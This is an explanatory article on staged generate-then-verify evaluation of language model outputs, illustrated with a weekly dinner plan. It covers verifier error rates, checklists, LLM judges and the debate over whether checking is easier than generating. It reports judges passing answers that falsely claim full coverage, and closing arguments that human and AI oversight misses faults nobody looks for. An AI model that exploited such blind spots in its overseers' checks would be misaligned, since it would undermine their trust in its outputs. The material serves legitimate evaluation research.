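# Generate-then-verify evaluation of open-ended language model outputs

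## Why free-form outputs are hard to score, and what staged checking is

Generate-then-verify evaluation is a way to assess language model outputs on tasks with many acceptable answers. A model first produces one or more candidate answers. Separate checks then accept, reject or rank them, usually through narrow yes-or-no questions. Researchers have applied the approach to, for example, how-to instructions and unanswered questions.

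A family of four wants a dinner plan for the week. One family member has a nut allergy, the week's shopping can cost at most 90 euros, weekday cooking can take at most 30 minutes, and the oven will not work on Wednesday. A language model can write a reasonable-looking plan in seconds, but somebody then has to decide whether the plan is any good.

### No answer key

There are far too many good plans to list. A cook who knows forty dishes can plan seven dinners without repeats in about 94 billion ways. Even if only one in a thousand met every requirement, there would be about 94 million good plans.

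Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define the problem formally: a question Q has a set A of all correct answers, and the evaluator must decide whether the model's response belongs to A. If A has one member, comparing two strings is almost enough, though the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings. If A has millions of members, nobody can list them all, so the evaluator needs another way to test membership.

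One old shortcut is to pick a single good plan as the reference and measure how much of its wording the candidate shares. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-used measures, count shared words and short word sequences. Suppose the reference has baked salmon on Tuesday and lentil soup on Wednesday. A candidate that swaps the two scores high because it shares nearly every word with the reference, but the plan fails because the oven doesn't work on Wednesday. Another candidate with seven completely different dishes might meet every requirement and still score low because it shares almost no words with the reference.

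*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of evaluation practice, warns that matching against one reference penalises valid paraphrases. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of how-to procedures, describes overlap measures as fast but inaccurate. In *Open Grounded Planning*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) had a reference plan for every task in their benchmark, but considered it unfair to require a match because each plan was only one way of doing the task.

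Comparing meanings instead of words does not fix the method. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, so a paraphrase can score well. But when *RECOM* (2026) tested BERTScore on open-ended questions from Reddit, five language models got almost identical scores. BERTScore would probably do little better on the salmon example, since swapping Tuesday and Wednesday barely changes what the text is about.

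### One grade for the whole plan

An evaluator can also ask for an overall grade without a reference. Human experts can give this grade, but it takes time and money. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, is cheaper.

Suppose the judge gives the dinner plan 8 out of 10. The two missing points might be for a dull menu or for a pesto with cashews, and the score doesn't show which. The allergy is a realistic worry. *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, a review, describes an early test in which Niszczota and Rybicka asked ChatGPT for diets that avoided allergens and found almond milk in nut-free ones. Another review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, puts the failures at 4 of 56. An average can hide a serious fault like this, which is why Sebastian Raschka prefers separate scores for each criterion, plus explicit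 checks for failures that should disqualify an answer however good the rest of it is.

A total score can leave out serious problems. Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, asked four chatbots for three-day diet plans for six women with polycystic ovary syndrome. Two dietitians scored the plans on ten items, for a total out of 100, and separately checked them against a list of red flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest median total, 92.5, yet both dietitians confirmed a red flag in five of its six plans. Most of those flags were fairly mild, raised because the share of energy from fat fell outside a set range, which the study treats as a matter for professional review. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a more serious error in all six of its plans, which declared at least 1,400 kilocalories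 a day but contained fewer than 1,200. A reader who saw only its median total, 62.5, would think the plans were mediocre but wouldn't know that they underfed the patient and overstated their calories.

Scoring each type of requirement separately can show differences that a single grade would hide. *ShanLiangRen* (2026), which presents a meal-planning system, reports that its plans met 100% of individual hard constraints, such as forbidden ingredients, but only 78.9% of the nutrient goals that a nutritionist checked.

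Overall grades also depend heavily on the grader. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had three Anthropic models grade the same correct reports on a generic scale from 1 to 5, with a 5 needed to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. When the same models used six hand-written yes-or-no checks, they passed between 95.8% and 100% of the reports.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring schemes, distinguishes three kinds. A holistic scheme gives one overall judgment, an analytic scheme scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic scheme reduces each criterion to a proposition that is either true or false of the output. Staged checking is mostly atomic. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replacing scores on loose dimensions with a fixed checklist raised the correlation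 between different LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges could still all be wrong together, and the paper leaves the comparison with human experts for later work.

Narrow questions don't guarantee reliable scores, either. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* also tested a machine-generated checklist, and the judges using it passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. Çalık and colleagues found that their two dietitians agreed well on total scores but gave the same mark for a plan's internal consistency only 58% of the time.

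### Generator, verifier and stages

The model that writes the dinner plan is the generator, and each plan it writes is a candidate. A verifier accepts or rejects candidates, and may be a program that adds up prices, a trained classifier, an LLM judge or a dietitian. The verifier's job is a discriminative task, which means choosing or classifying (yes or no, A or B, which step is wrong) with no free writing.

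Staged checking splits the job of scoring a free-form output, such as a plan for a week of dinners, into narrower checks. A plausibility check tests whether the candidate makes sense as a week of dinners. An item-level check tests one dinner against the requirements that apply to it, such as whether it contains nuts or whether Wednesday's dish needs an oven. A whole-plan check tests whether the seven dinners work together, for instance whether the shopping stays under 90 euros. A candidate passes if it gets through every stage.

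None of this requires a reference plan. Chandak and colleagues give an example from mathematics. If the task is to produce a graph that contains a cycle, checking the answer for a cycle can be simpler than matching it to a reference graph. The same is true of the dinner plan, at least for the requirements someone has stated. The claim that judging a plan is easier than writing one is separate and disputed.

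### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can pass a bad candidate, which is a false acceptance (many papers write "false positive"), or fail a good one, which is a false rejection ("false negative"). People make both errors. Chang and colleagues asked human annotators to find critical failures in how-to procedures, meaning faults bad enough to prevent the goal. At first, many annotators flagged any departure from the reference as critical, while others overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Better training materials and a qualification test raised agreement between annotators from 0.27 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

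Suppose a generator writes 100 dinner plans, 13 of them are good, and a verifier sorts them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Bad plans | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are good before any checking, here 13%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good, here 10 of 25, or 40%. Recall is the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, here 10 of 13, or 77%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 82 of 100.

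A verifier that rejects every plan without checking it is right about all 87 bad plans and wrong about the 13 good ones, so its accuracy is 87%. That is five points higher than the accuracy of the verifier in the table, but this verifier is useless because the family gets no dinner plan. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it accepts nothing.

The same thing happens with published numbers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unsolved questions and built a set of "validators" to screen models' answers. Measuring the validators required questions with known answers, so *UQ* used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard exam-style benchmark. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate. The most accurate validator, a multi-stage pipeline that required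 two models to agree, reached 85.4%. It was still useful, because 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, about three times the base rate, but it also rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

Accuracy can therefore mislead badly when good candidates are rare, and it is safer to report the two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates that are accepted (15 of 87 in the table, or 17%), and the false-rejection rate is the share of good candidates that are rejected (3 of 13, or 23%). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring both against answers of known quality and reporting them for each line of a checklist. Its judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from a response and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

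Even with rates that look good, a verifier's precision depends on the base rate. Given 100 dinner plans of which 13 are good, a verifier with these two rates would accept all 13 along with about 9 bad ones, for a precision of 59%. If 50 of the 100 were good, the same verifier would accept about 50 good plans and 5 bad ones, for a precision of 91%.

### Filtering, scoring and substitution

People put checks like these to three uses, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

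Filtering is the most direct use of a verifier. The generator writes many candidates, the verifier discards most of them, and a person looks at the rest. Nie and colleagues use their validators to rule out wrong answers before human experts spend time on them. They want high precision even if it lowers recall, since wrong answers to hard questions often look promising and expert time is expensive. The family should want the same, because a false rejection means asking the model again, while a false acceptance might lead them to serve cashews. Filtering only helps if the batch contains a good candidate. At a base rate of 13%, a batch of ten independent plans contains no good ones about a quarter of the time, and any plan the verifier accepts from such a batch is a mistake.

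The second use is to score the generator by its pass rate, the share of its candidates that the verifier accepts. Chang and colleagues do this with how-to procedures: an LLM judge looks for critical failures, and a model's score is the share of its procedures with none. Comparing generators this way relies on a more demanding assumption, that the verifier's two error rates are the same for all of them. If they are, the ranking can be correct even when the pass rates are not accurate. In the table above, the pass rate is 25%, nearly twice the true share of good plans. If a second generator wrote 26 good plans in 100, the same error rates would give it a pass rate of about 33%, and it would rightly rank higher. But if a third generator wrote only 13 good plans, and its bad plans were so persuasive that the verifier accepted 30% of them, its pass rate would be 36% and it would wrongly rank first.

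Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rate varies between generators. In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar judge on plans for everyday tasks, and it passed about 20% of the plans that human annotators had failed. Yet one small model, Qwen3 4B, had a pass rate of only 11.2%, which is too low for the judge to have passed a fifth of that model's bad plans as well. The human-labelled sample was small (200 plans), so the gap is only suggestive. Nie and colleagues saw a larger effect on their exam questions, where Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one of six validators. They caution against building leaderboards on validators alone.

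In the third use, which could be called substitution, the model under test answers discriminative questions instead of writing a plan. It might be asked which of four dinners can be made without an oven, or which dish in a finished plan breaks the nut rule. These questions have known answers, so scoring doesn't require a judge. Rahmani and colleagues built four such tasks from 6,885 wikiHow procedures, asking models to choose the last step, recover a missing step, spot a wrong one, and put shuffled steps in order.

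Substitution assumes that models which choose well also write well. This assumption can fail when the options give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. In support of the assumption, Rahmani and colleagues found that models that were better at ordering shuffled steps also tended to write more valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 14 model configurations. They add that the relationship holds between models but not for individual procedures, so each plan still has to be checked.

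## How the plausibility, item and whole-plan checks are built

The family's dinner plan can show how a whole checking pipeline runs. Published systems divide the work differently, and the three-check version below combines parts of several. The family's requirements are still no nuts, at most 90 euros of shopping, at most 30 minutes of cooking on weekdays, and no oven on Wednesday.

### From free text to a list of dinners

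The generator first writes several candidates. Repeating the same prompt gives some variety, and changing the prompt can give more. For *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) collected 140,000 everyday plans from GPT-3, randomly varying the example plans in the prompt and the wording of the instruction.

Suppose the model writes three dinner plans. Plan A names five dinners and then gives tips on freezing leftovers. Plan B has seven dinners, costs 84 euros and includes pasta with cashew pesto on Friday. Plan C also has seven dinners.

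The next step is to parse each plan into items, here one row per dinner. Plan C becomes this table (a real one would also list the ingredients):

| Day | Dinner | Minutes | Oven | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Lentil soup | 30 | no | 8 |
| Tuesday | Baked salmon with couscous | 25 | yes | 19 |
| Wednesday | Vegetable omelette | 15 | no | 7 |
| Thursday | Chicken stir-fry | 25 | no | 14 |
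| Friday | Prawn pasta | 20 | no | 17 |
| Saturday | Beef stew | 120 | no | 20 |
| Sunday | Roast chicken | 90 | yes | 15 |

In the travel tasks of *DeepPlanning* (2026), a planning benchmark, a language model does this conversion and code then runs all the checks. The conversion can also introduce errors. If the parser records Plan B's cashew pesto as "pesto", every later check uses the wrong ingredients. A format check can detect a missing column, but it would not catch this error.

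### The plausibility check

For the plausibility check, the verifier reads the plan and the goal (a week of dinners) but none of the family's requirements. It then answers the prompt "Is this a sensible plan for seven household dinners? Answer yes or no." Plan A fails because it has only five dinners. Plans B and C pass. Plan B should pass here because cashew pesto is a normal pasta sauce, and this check can't detect the allergy problem. It is meant to remove candidates that aren't worth a closer look.

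Brahman and colleagues built a filter of this kind. Crowdworkers judged 13,000 of GPT-3's plans for topic, order, completeness and whether the goal was achievable. Three people judged each plan, and one favourable vote was enough on every criterion except completeness, which needed two. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the full collection. About 58,000 of the 140,000 plans passed, and 74% of those were valid.

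### The item-level checks

An item-level check covers one row of the table and the requirements for that day. For Friday, the questions are "Is every ingredient of this dinner free of nuts?" and "Does this dinner take 30 minutes or less to cook?" Wednesday has an extra question about the oven, and the weekend dinners have only the nut question, which makes 13 questions for the week. Plan C passes all 13, while Plan B fails on Friday's pesto.

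An item-level check covers one dinner at a time, so it can't detect that Plan C is over budget for the week. No dinner in the plan breaks a rule on its own, including the prawn pasta at 17 euros.

PlaSma, a system that Brahman and colleagues built to make small models better at planning, uses an early, related check that gives the verifier slightly more input. Its "step verifier" takes the goal, the plan so far and one proposed next step, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training it required examples of bad steps, but no such collection existed, so the researchers took 3,000 human-written plans and imitated common model errors by swapping steps, repeating earlier ones and skipping necessary ones. This gave 47,000 examples of good and bad next steps. On held-out examples, the verifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78%.

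PlaSma uses the verifier during generation. It proposes several next steps, scores each resulting partial plan by weighting the generator's probability and the verifier's score equally, and keeps the few that score highest. Human raters gave the smallest model's plans 3.17 out of 5 for overall quality with ordinary search and 4.28 with verifier-guided search.

The damaged plans are easy to produce as training data, but some of their labels must be wrong. A person can fetch the toothpaste before the toothbrush, yet a plan with those two steps swapped would be labeled bad. A verifier trained on such labels will reject some good plans. The damaged plans also include no mistakes like the cashew pesto, where the step comes at the right point but has the wrong contents.

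Another way to keep item checks easy is to split up the writing as well. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) does this with CHASE, a method for producing test problems. To build a long maths problem, the generator starts with a short one, in which Jack ends up with four pens, and adds a link, such as Jill having three times as many. Two other models then solve the new link, and both must get the generator's answer, 12. If either gets a different answer, the pipeline discards the link and tries again from the last good version. The verifiers check only one link at a time, even though the finished problem can have eight.

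Patel and colleagues also asked a model to write harder problems directly, and found errors in 34 of the 100 they read. CHASE makes many calls to the verifier and discards much of what the generator writes. The researchers didn't check every finished problem by hand, and they expect that some errors remain. In the dinner example, CHASE would write and check Monday's dinner before starting on Tuesday's. Each check would be small, but the money might not run out until Saturday, so the checks on earlier days could all pass.

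### The whole-plan check

The whole-plan check uses the full table to answer the question "Does the shopping for all seven dinners cost 90 euros or less?" Plan C costs 100 euros, so it fails. Replacing Friday's prawns with tomato pasta for 6 euros would bring the total to 89 euros, and the plan would pass. Other whole-plan questions are about order and conflicts, for example whether Thursday's dinner uses leftovers from a chicken that the family won't roast until Sunday.

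This check can't detect mistakes in the table itself. If the parser recorded 7 euros for the salmon, the sum would come to 88 and Plan C would pass.

Totals matter in medical diets. People with phenylketonuria, for example, need a measured amount of phenylalanine, a component of protein, each day because they can't break it down properly. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* describes a test of 48 one-day plans that ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 wrote for simulated patients. The researchers recalculated the nutrients with separate software and found that 36 of the plans provided less phenylalanine than prescribed. Three dietitians also scored the plans on a 25-item checklist, but their agreement on individual plans was modest. It makes sense to use software to calculate totals and ask dietitians to judge only what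 software can't.

Whole-plan checks are also easy to write incorrectly. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prints a three-day factory schedule written by a model, along with a list of its errors. One listed error is that the schedule uses 177 kg of raw material on the third day, when only 174 kg is available. But the schedule used 9 kg less than was delivered on the second day, and the printed task has no rule that leftover material is discarded, so 183 kg should have been available. The check seems to have compared each day's use with that day's delivery instead of keeping a running balance. The schedule should still have failed, because it left one batch unfinished.

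### Combining the verdicts

The pipeline has now applied up to 15 yes-or-no questions to each plan: one about plausibility, 13 about single dinners and one about the whole week. Plans B and C each get 14 yeses. If the score is the share of yeses, both get 93%, so a plan that could put someone in hospital can still score highly.

Requiring a yes to every question avoids this. Zhao and colleagues report both scores for their benchmark, which covers more than 30 types of planning task. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of checklist items on average but met every item on only 63% of tasks. *DeepPlanning* uses a compromise for its common-sense score. It groups 21 checks under eight headings, and a plan earns an eighth of the score for each heading under which it passes every check.

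Having a program apply the combining rule is safer than leaving it to an LLM judge. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judges correct checklists written by people and found that the judges still let minor requirements make up for a failed essential one. One task required the name of a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five items. A judge that treated the nut rule this way would pass Plan B.

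When a plan must pass every check, the order of the checks affects the total cost but not which plans pass. Suppose a code check costs 0.1 cents per plan and rejects 30% of plans, while an LLM judge costs 2 cents per plan and rejects 40%, whichever runs first. If checking stops at the first failure, 100 plans cost 1.50 euros with the code check first and 2.06 euros with the judge first. Running the code check first costs less because the judge then evaluates only the 70 plans that passed it.

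Stopping at the first failed check is fine for a family that only wants a good plan, but it can hide errors from anyone studying what a generator gets wrong. If a plan contains nuts and is also over budget, only the nuts would be recorded. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) therefore tells its judge to continue past the first error and assess six categories of error independently.

### Yes-or-no questions or a scale

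A yes-or-no question suits the nut rule, where half-compliance is worthless, but less clearly suits qualities such as variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether such questions work for these qualities in *CheckEval*. In their method, people first choose the dimensions to assess, such as fluency, and divide them into narrower parts. Each part gets a starting question, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A language model adds variations and more specific versions, such as a question about the spelling of names. It then removes questions that repeat others, stray from the dimension, or have a "yes" that doesn't indicate better quality. The final score is the share of questions answered "yes".

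CheckEval, which scores text with a checklist, raised the average agreement between 12 judge models by 0.45 compared with methods that rate text on a scale. Its scores also usually matched human ratings better, though the gain depended on the judge. On summaries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.50 with GPT-4o as the judge, against 0.32 for G-Eval, a scale-based method. With Mistral Large it was 0.55 against 0.52. On dialogue, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, CheckEval did slightly worse (0.59 against 0.62).

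*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research assistants, reports that agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher without a grade for partial credit. Some of that gain probably comes from having fewer grades to choose from. The study measures agreement as an F1 score averaged over the grades, and random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common grades and 0.50 with two.

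If an evaluator does want a scale, its range matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The models agreed with the people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't test yes-or-no questions. For the dinner plan, it would be reasonable to use yes-or-no questions for the family's requirements and a scale from 0 to 5 to choose among the plans that pass.

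### Code, classifiers and judges

Code is the obvious choice for checking the budget, since it adds up prices the same way every time. The nut rule is harder to check. A program that searches the ingredients for "nut" will reject butternut squash and nutmeg, and it will accept romesco, a Spanish sauce that usually contains almonds. An LLM judge can probably recognize what is in romesco, but its answer may change from one run to the next. A trained classifier such as PlaSma's takes little compute to run, but it needs thousands of labelled examples and can't be expected to catch kinds of error missing from them.

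Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a firm distinction between these tools. In their proposed design, LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests plans and a set of "critics" checks them. Hard critics check correctness, including timing and resources, and must be programs or simulators that don't make mistakes within their own model of the task. Soft critics check style and preferences, and can be language models. The researchers argued, mainly from evidence on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, that the language models of the time couldn't reliably verify plans. But they found that language models could write the code for many critics. For the family, a model could write the budget check once, and a person could read it before anyone relied on it.

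If a judge's answers vary, the pipeline can query it several times, or query several models, and count the votes. CHASE requires a unanimous yes for its maths problems, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The false rejections matter less because CHASE can always generate another problem. Its two verifiers come from different companies, which makes them less likely to share the same weaknesses.

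### Rejecting a plan or repairing it

When Plan C fails, the pipeline can discard it or send it back to the generator. Kambhampati and colleagues list several levels of feedback, from "No, try again" to a full list of errors, and a critic can also suggest a fix. For Plan C, the most helpful message would be that the week is 10 euros over budget and that Friday's prawns cost 17. The generator might then replace the prawns with tomato sauce, or with cheap cashew pesto, which would fix the budget but break the nut rule. A repaired plan therefore has to go through every check again.

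In experiments on Blocks World, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems without help. With feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. The second figure measures the whole system, so comparing generators also requires recording how often the first draft passes.

LLM-Modulo's main attraction is that its hard critics are sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they check. Every plan the system outputs therefore follows those rules, however unreliable the generator is. But the system isn't complete, meaning it can fail to find a good plan even when one exists, because the critics can only accept what the generator proposes. When the same researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions in Blocks World, VAL was as reliable as before, but the model rarely proposed a valid plan, and the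 system reached only about 10%.

Soundness also depends on the data the critics use. A budget check that uses last year's prices can add them correctly and still approve a plan the family can't afford.

### Who writes the questions

So far, the family supplied the requirements and someone turned them into 15 questions. Benchmarks need thousands of questions, so developers often use a model to write them.

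Zhao and colleagues make this easier by choosing the constraints before the task exists. Twenty annotators and a group of researchers studied real planning problems and sorted their typical constraints into basic, medium and hard. For each new task, the pipeline initially draws one to three basic constraints, up to two medium ones and at most one hard one. A model then writes the task together with a checklist that states how to verify each item. A second model attempts the task and a third grades the attempt. If the attempt passes every item, the pipeline makes a harder version of the task.

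Even with this head start, people had to correct the results. In an audit, 14% of the tasks needed repairs to their underlying information, such as adding a missing rule, before they could be used. Missing checklist items were a common problem.

Writing questions for somebody else's request is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, asking them to pick the one that people preferred. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 57.8% of the time with criteria it had written itself, and 84.9% of the time with criteria that people had written from the instruction alone. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges they compared. The researchers chose difficult pairs, often ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

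Some of the model-written criteria rewarded the wrong thing. One user asked for a program that would convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human criteria required the answer to admit this. The model's criteria required particular software libraries and full coverage, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything. Chen and colleagues add that criteria vary considerably between models, so which model writes the checklist can affect the result.

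Models may be better at writing good criteria than at choosing among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model write criteria for reports on company acquisitions and compared them with lists written by senior professionals. The full pool covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria, but the 60 ranked highest by an automatic method covered only 34.9%. A different 60 would have matched the full pool's coverage. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, so in the dinner example, forty versions of "includes vegetables" could displace the only criterion about Wednesday's oven. The test had just four tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched, so the exact figures are uncertain.

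A question on the list can also be too vague to help. A checker could answer yes to "Is this dinner suitable for the family?" when the dinner is cashew pesto, but it should answer no to "Is every ingredient free of nuts?" *RubricArmor* (2026) shows examples of wrong answers that pass because a criterion is missing or loosely worded.

### Requirements that nobody listed

Some missing questions are easy to find. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a new question for each requirement that the checklist doesn't fully cover, which would catch a forgotten oven rule. The model is told to skip anything that doesn't trace back to the user's own words, which guards against invented requirements but also excludes those the user left unstated.

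People leave many requirements unstated. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks whether or not anyone asks for them. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that teachers marking essays often use private criteria in addition to the ones they give students.

Meal plans have the same problem. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations* found that chatbots' plans for people with kidney disease included foods that were hard to get or uncommon in the local diet, including quinoa, tofu and low-phosphorus milk substitutes. None of these foods would fail a nutrient checklist.

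Kambhampati and colleagues have the user fill in the missing requirements with a model's help. The family could spend five minutes on this before asking for a plan, and might remember that nobody will eat fish twice in a week. They probably won't think of everything, so someone should still read a plan that passes the checks before going shopping.

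## Arguments about whether checking is easier than producing

The case for checking depends on the idea that correctly answering questions about a dinner plan takes less skill than writing a good one, even if it takes more time. A language model can write the plan in seconds, and answering the pipeline's questions about it, of which there can be up to 15, may well take longer. Researchers disagree about how often checking takes less skill, partly because they mean different things by "easier".

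### Solutions that are quick to check

In the 2026 blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up its 44,850 pairs.

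The class NP contains problems like this one, where every correct "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence (here, the list of names) that a computer can check quickly. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether NP contains any other problems is an open question, known as P versus NP. If it does, some solutions are quick to check even though no quick method can always find them.

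Most of the support for that view is indirect. Another post on the blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), notes that many people have looked for quick methods for the hardest NP problems without success, but that this is not mathematical evidence. The author finds it more persuasive that a quick method for any one of these problems would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm,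 discovered by an internal Claude model, whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

Search can therefore take less time than the hypothesis allowed, but the result doesn't settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

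Even an answer to P versus NP might not matter much in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP but only through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing programs still handle the cases people care about. The family's dinner-planning problem is also small. If one plan in a thousand meets every requirement, a program that generates random plans and checks each one will need about a thousand tries on average.

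### Verifier's law and the bug example

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier, or is harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test.

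Preparation can make checking easier. Someone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read every line of code. Similarly, the family's 15 questions take effort to write once, but then make each new plan easy to check.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It has five conditions, and two requirements for a dinner plan show how differently they can apply:

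| Condition | "Costs at most 90 euros" | "Keeps the family healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only roughly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many families |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, if the prices are right | No, health has many causes |
| Evaluators can rank solutions, beyond pass or fail | Yes, by cost | Only roughly |

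As evidence, Wei says that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far and that most of them were easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would have difficulty becoming popular. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that people chose because they were easy to check. It supports the law for those tasks, but gives little indication of how many useful tasks resemble them.

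Jan Leike, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, says in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that "evaluation is easier than generation" and calls this a very general principle. If a language model writes an entire code base, a person reading it will probably miss subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Leike also cites sports spectators, who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphone buyers, who can compare phones without being able to build one.

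Leike cites some evidence from an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. But confirming a flaw is different from establishing that there are none. A parent can check a model's claim that Friday's pesto contains cashews by reading the label, but learns much less if the model says nothing about Saturday's sauce. Leike accepts that an assistant might miss bugs, and says that if it were perfect at finding them, evaluating the whole code base would still be easier than writing it.

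In the talk, Leike also describes extending the method. People would first train assistants on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use those assistants to evaluate harder tasks, and so on. He says it's difficult to know when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can evaluate directly. Checking can also become hard. In an exchange with the audience, Leike agrees that proving a bug exists may require a complicated test case that also needs checking.

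### Programs that halt and faults nobody looks for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking is generally easier than producing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition comes from thinking about NP. NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't be used to show that most problems have this property.

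Wentworth argues that checking can be harder than producing, using the example of programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly check, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply in the same discussion is that a customer can refuse examples that are hard to check. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches, measuring it precisely would be difficult, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a halting program can likewise reject any program they can't understand and ask for another, or demand a proof that it halts. The family could also reject any dinner that lists "house sauce" without its ingredients.

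Asking again works only when the checker knows that they can't tell whether an output is good. A commenter on another of Wentworth's essays, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs the reviewer confidently approves because they overlooked something. The commenter considers the second group more dangerous, though rare when the reviewer is good.

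In an essay about a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth says he thinks people commonly miss faults because they don't know what to look for. He expects that researching almost any household object, such as a refrigerator or a keyboard, would reveal faults worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, a parent who checks a dinner plan for nuts, cost, cooking time and use of the oven might never ask how much salt it contains.

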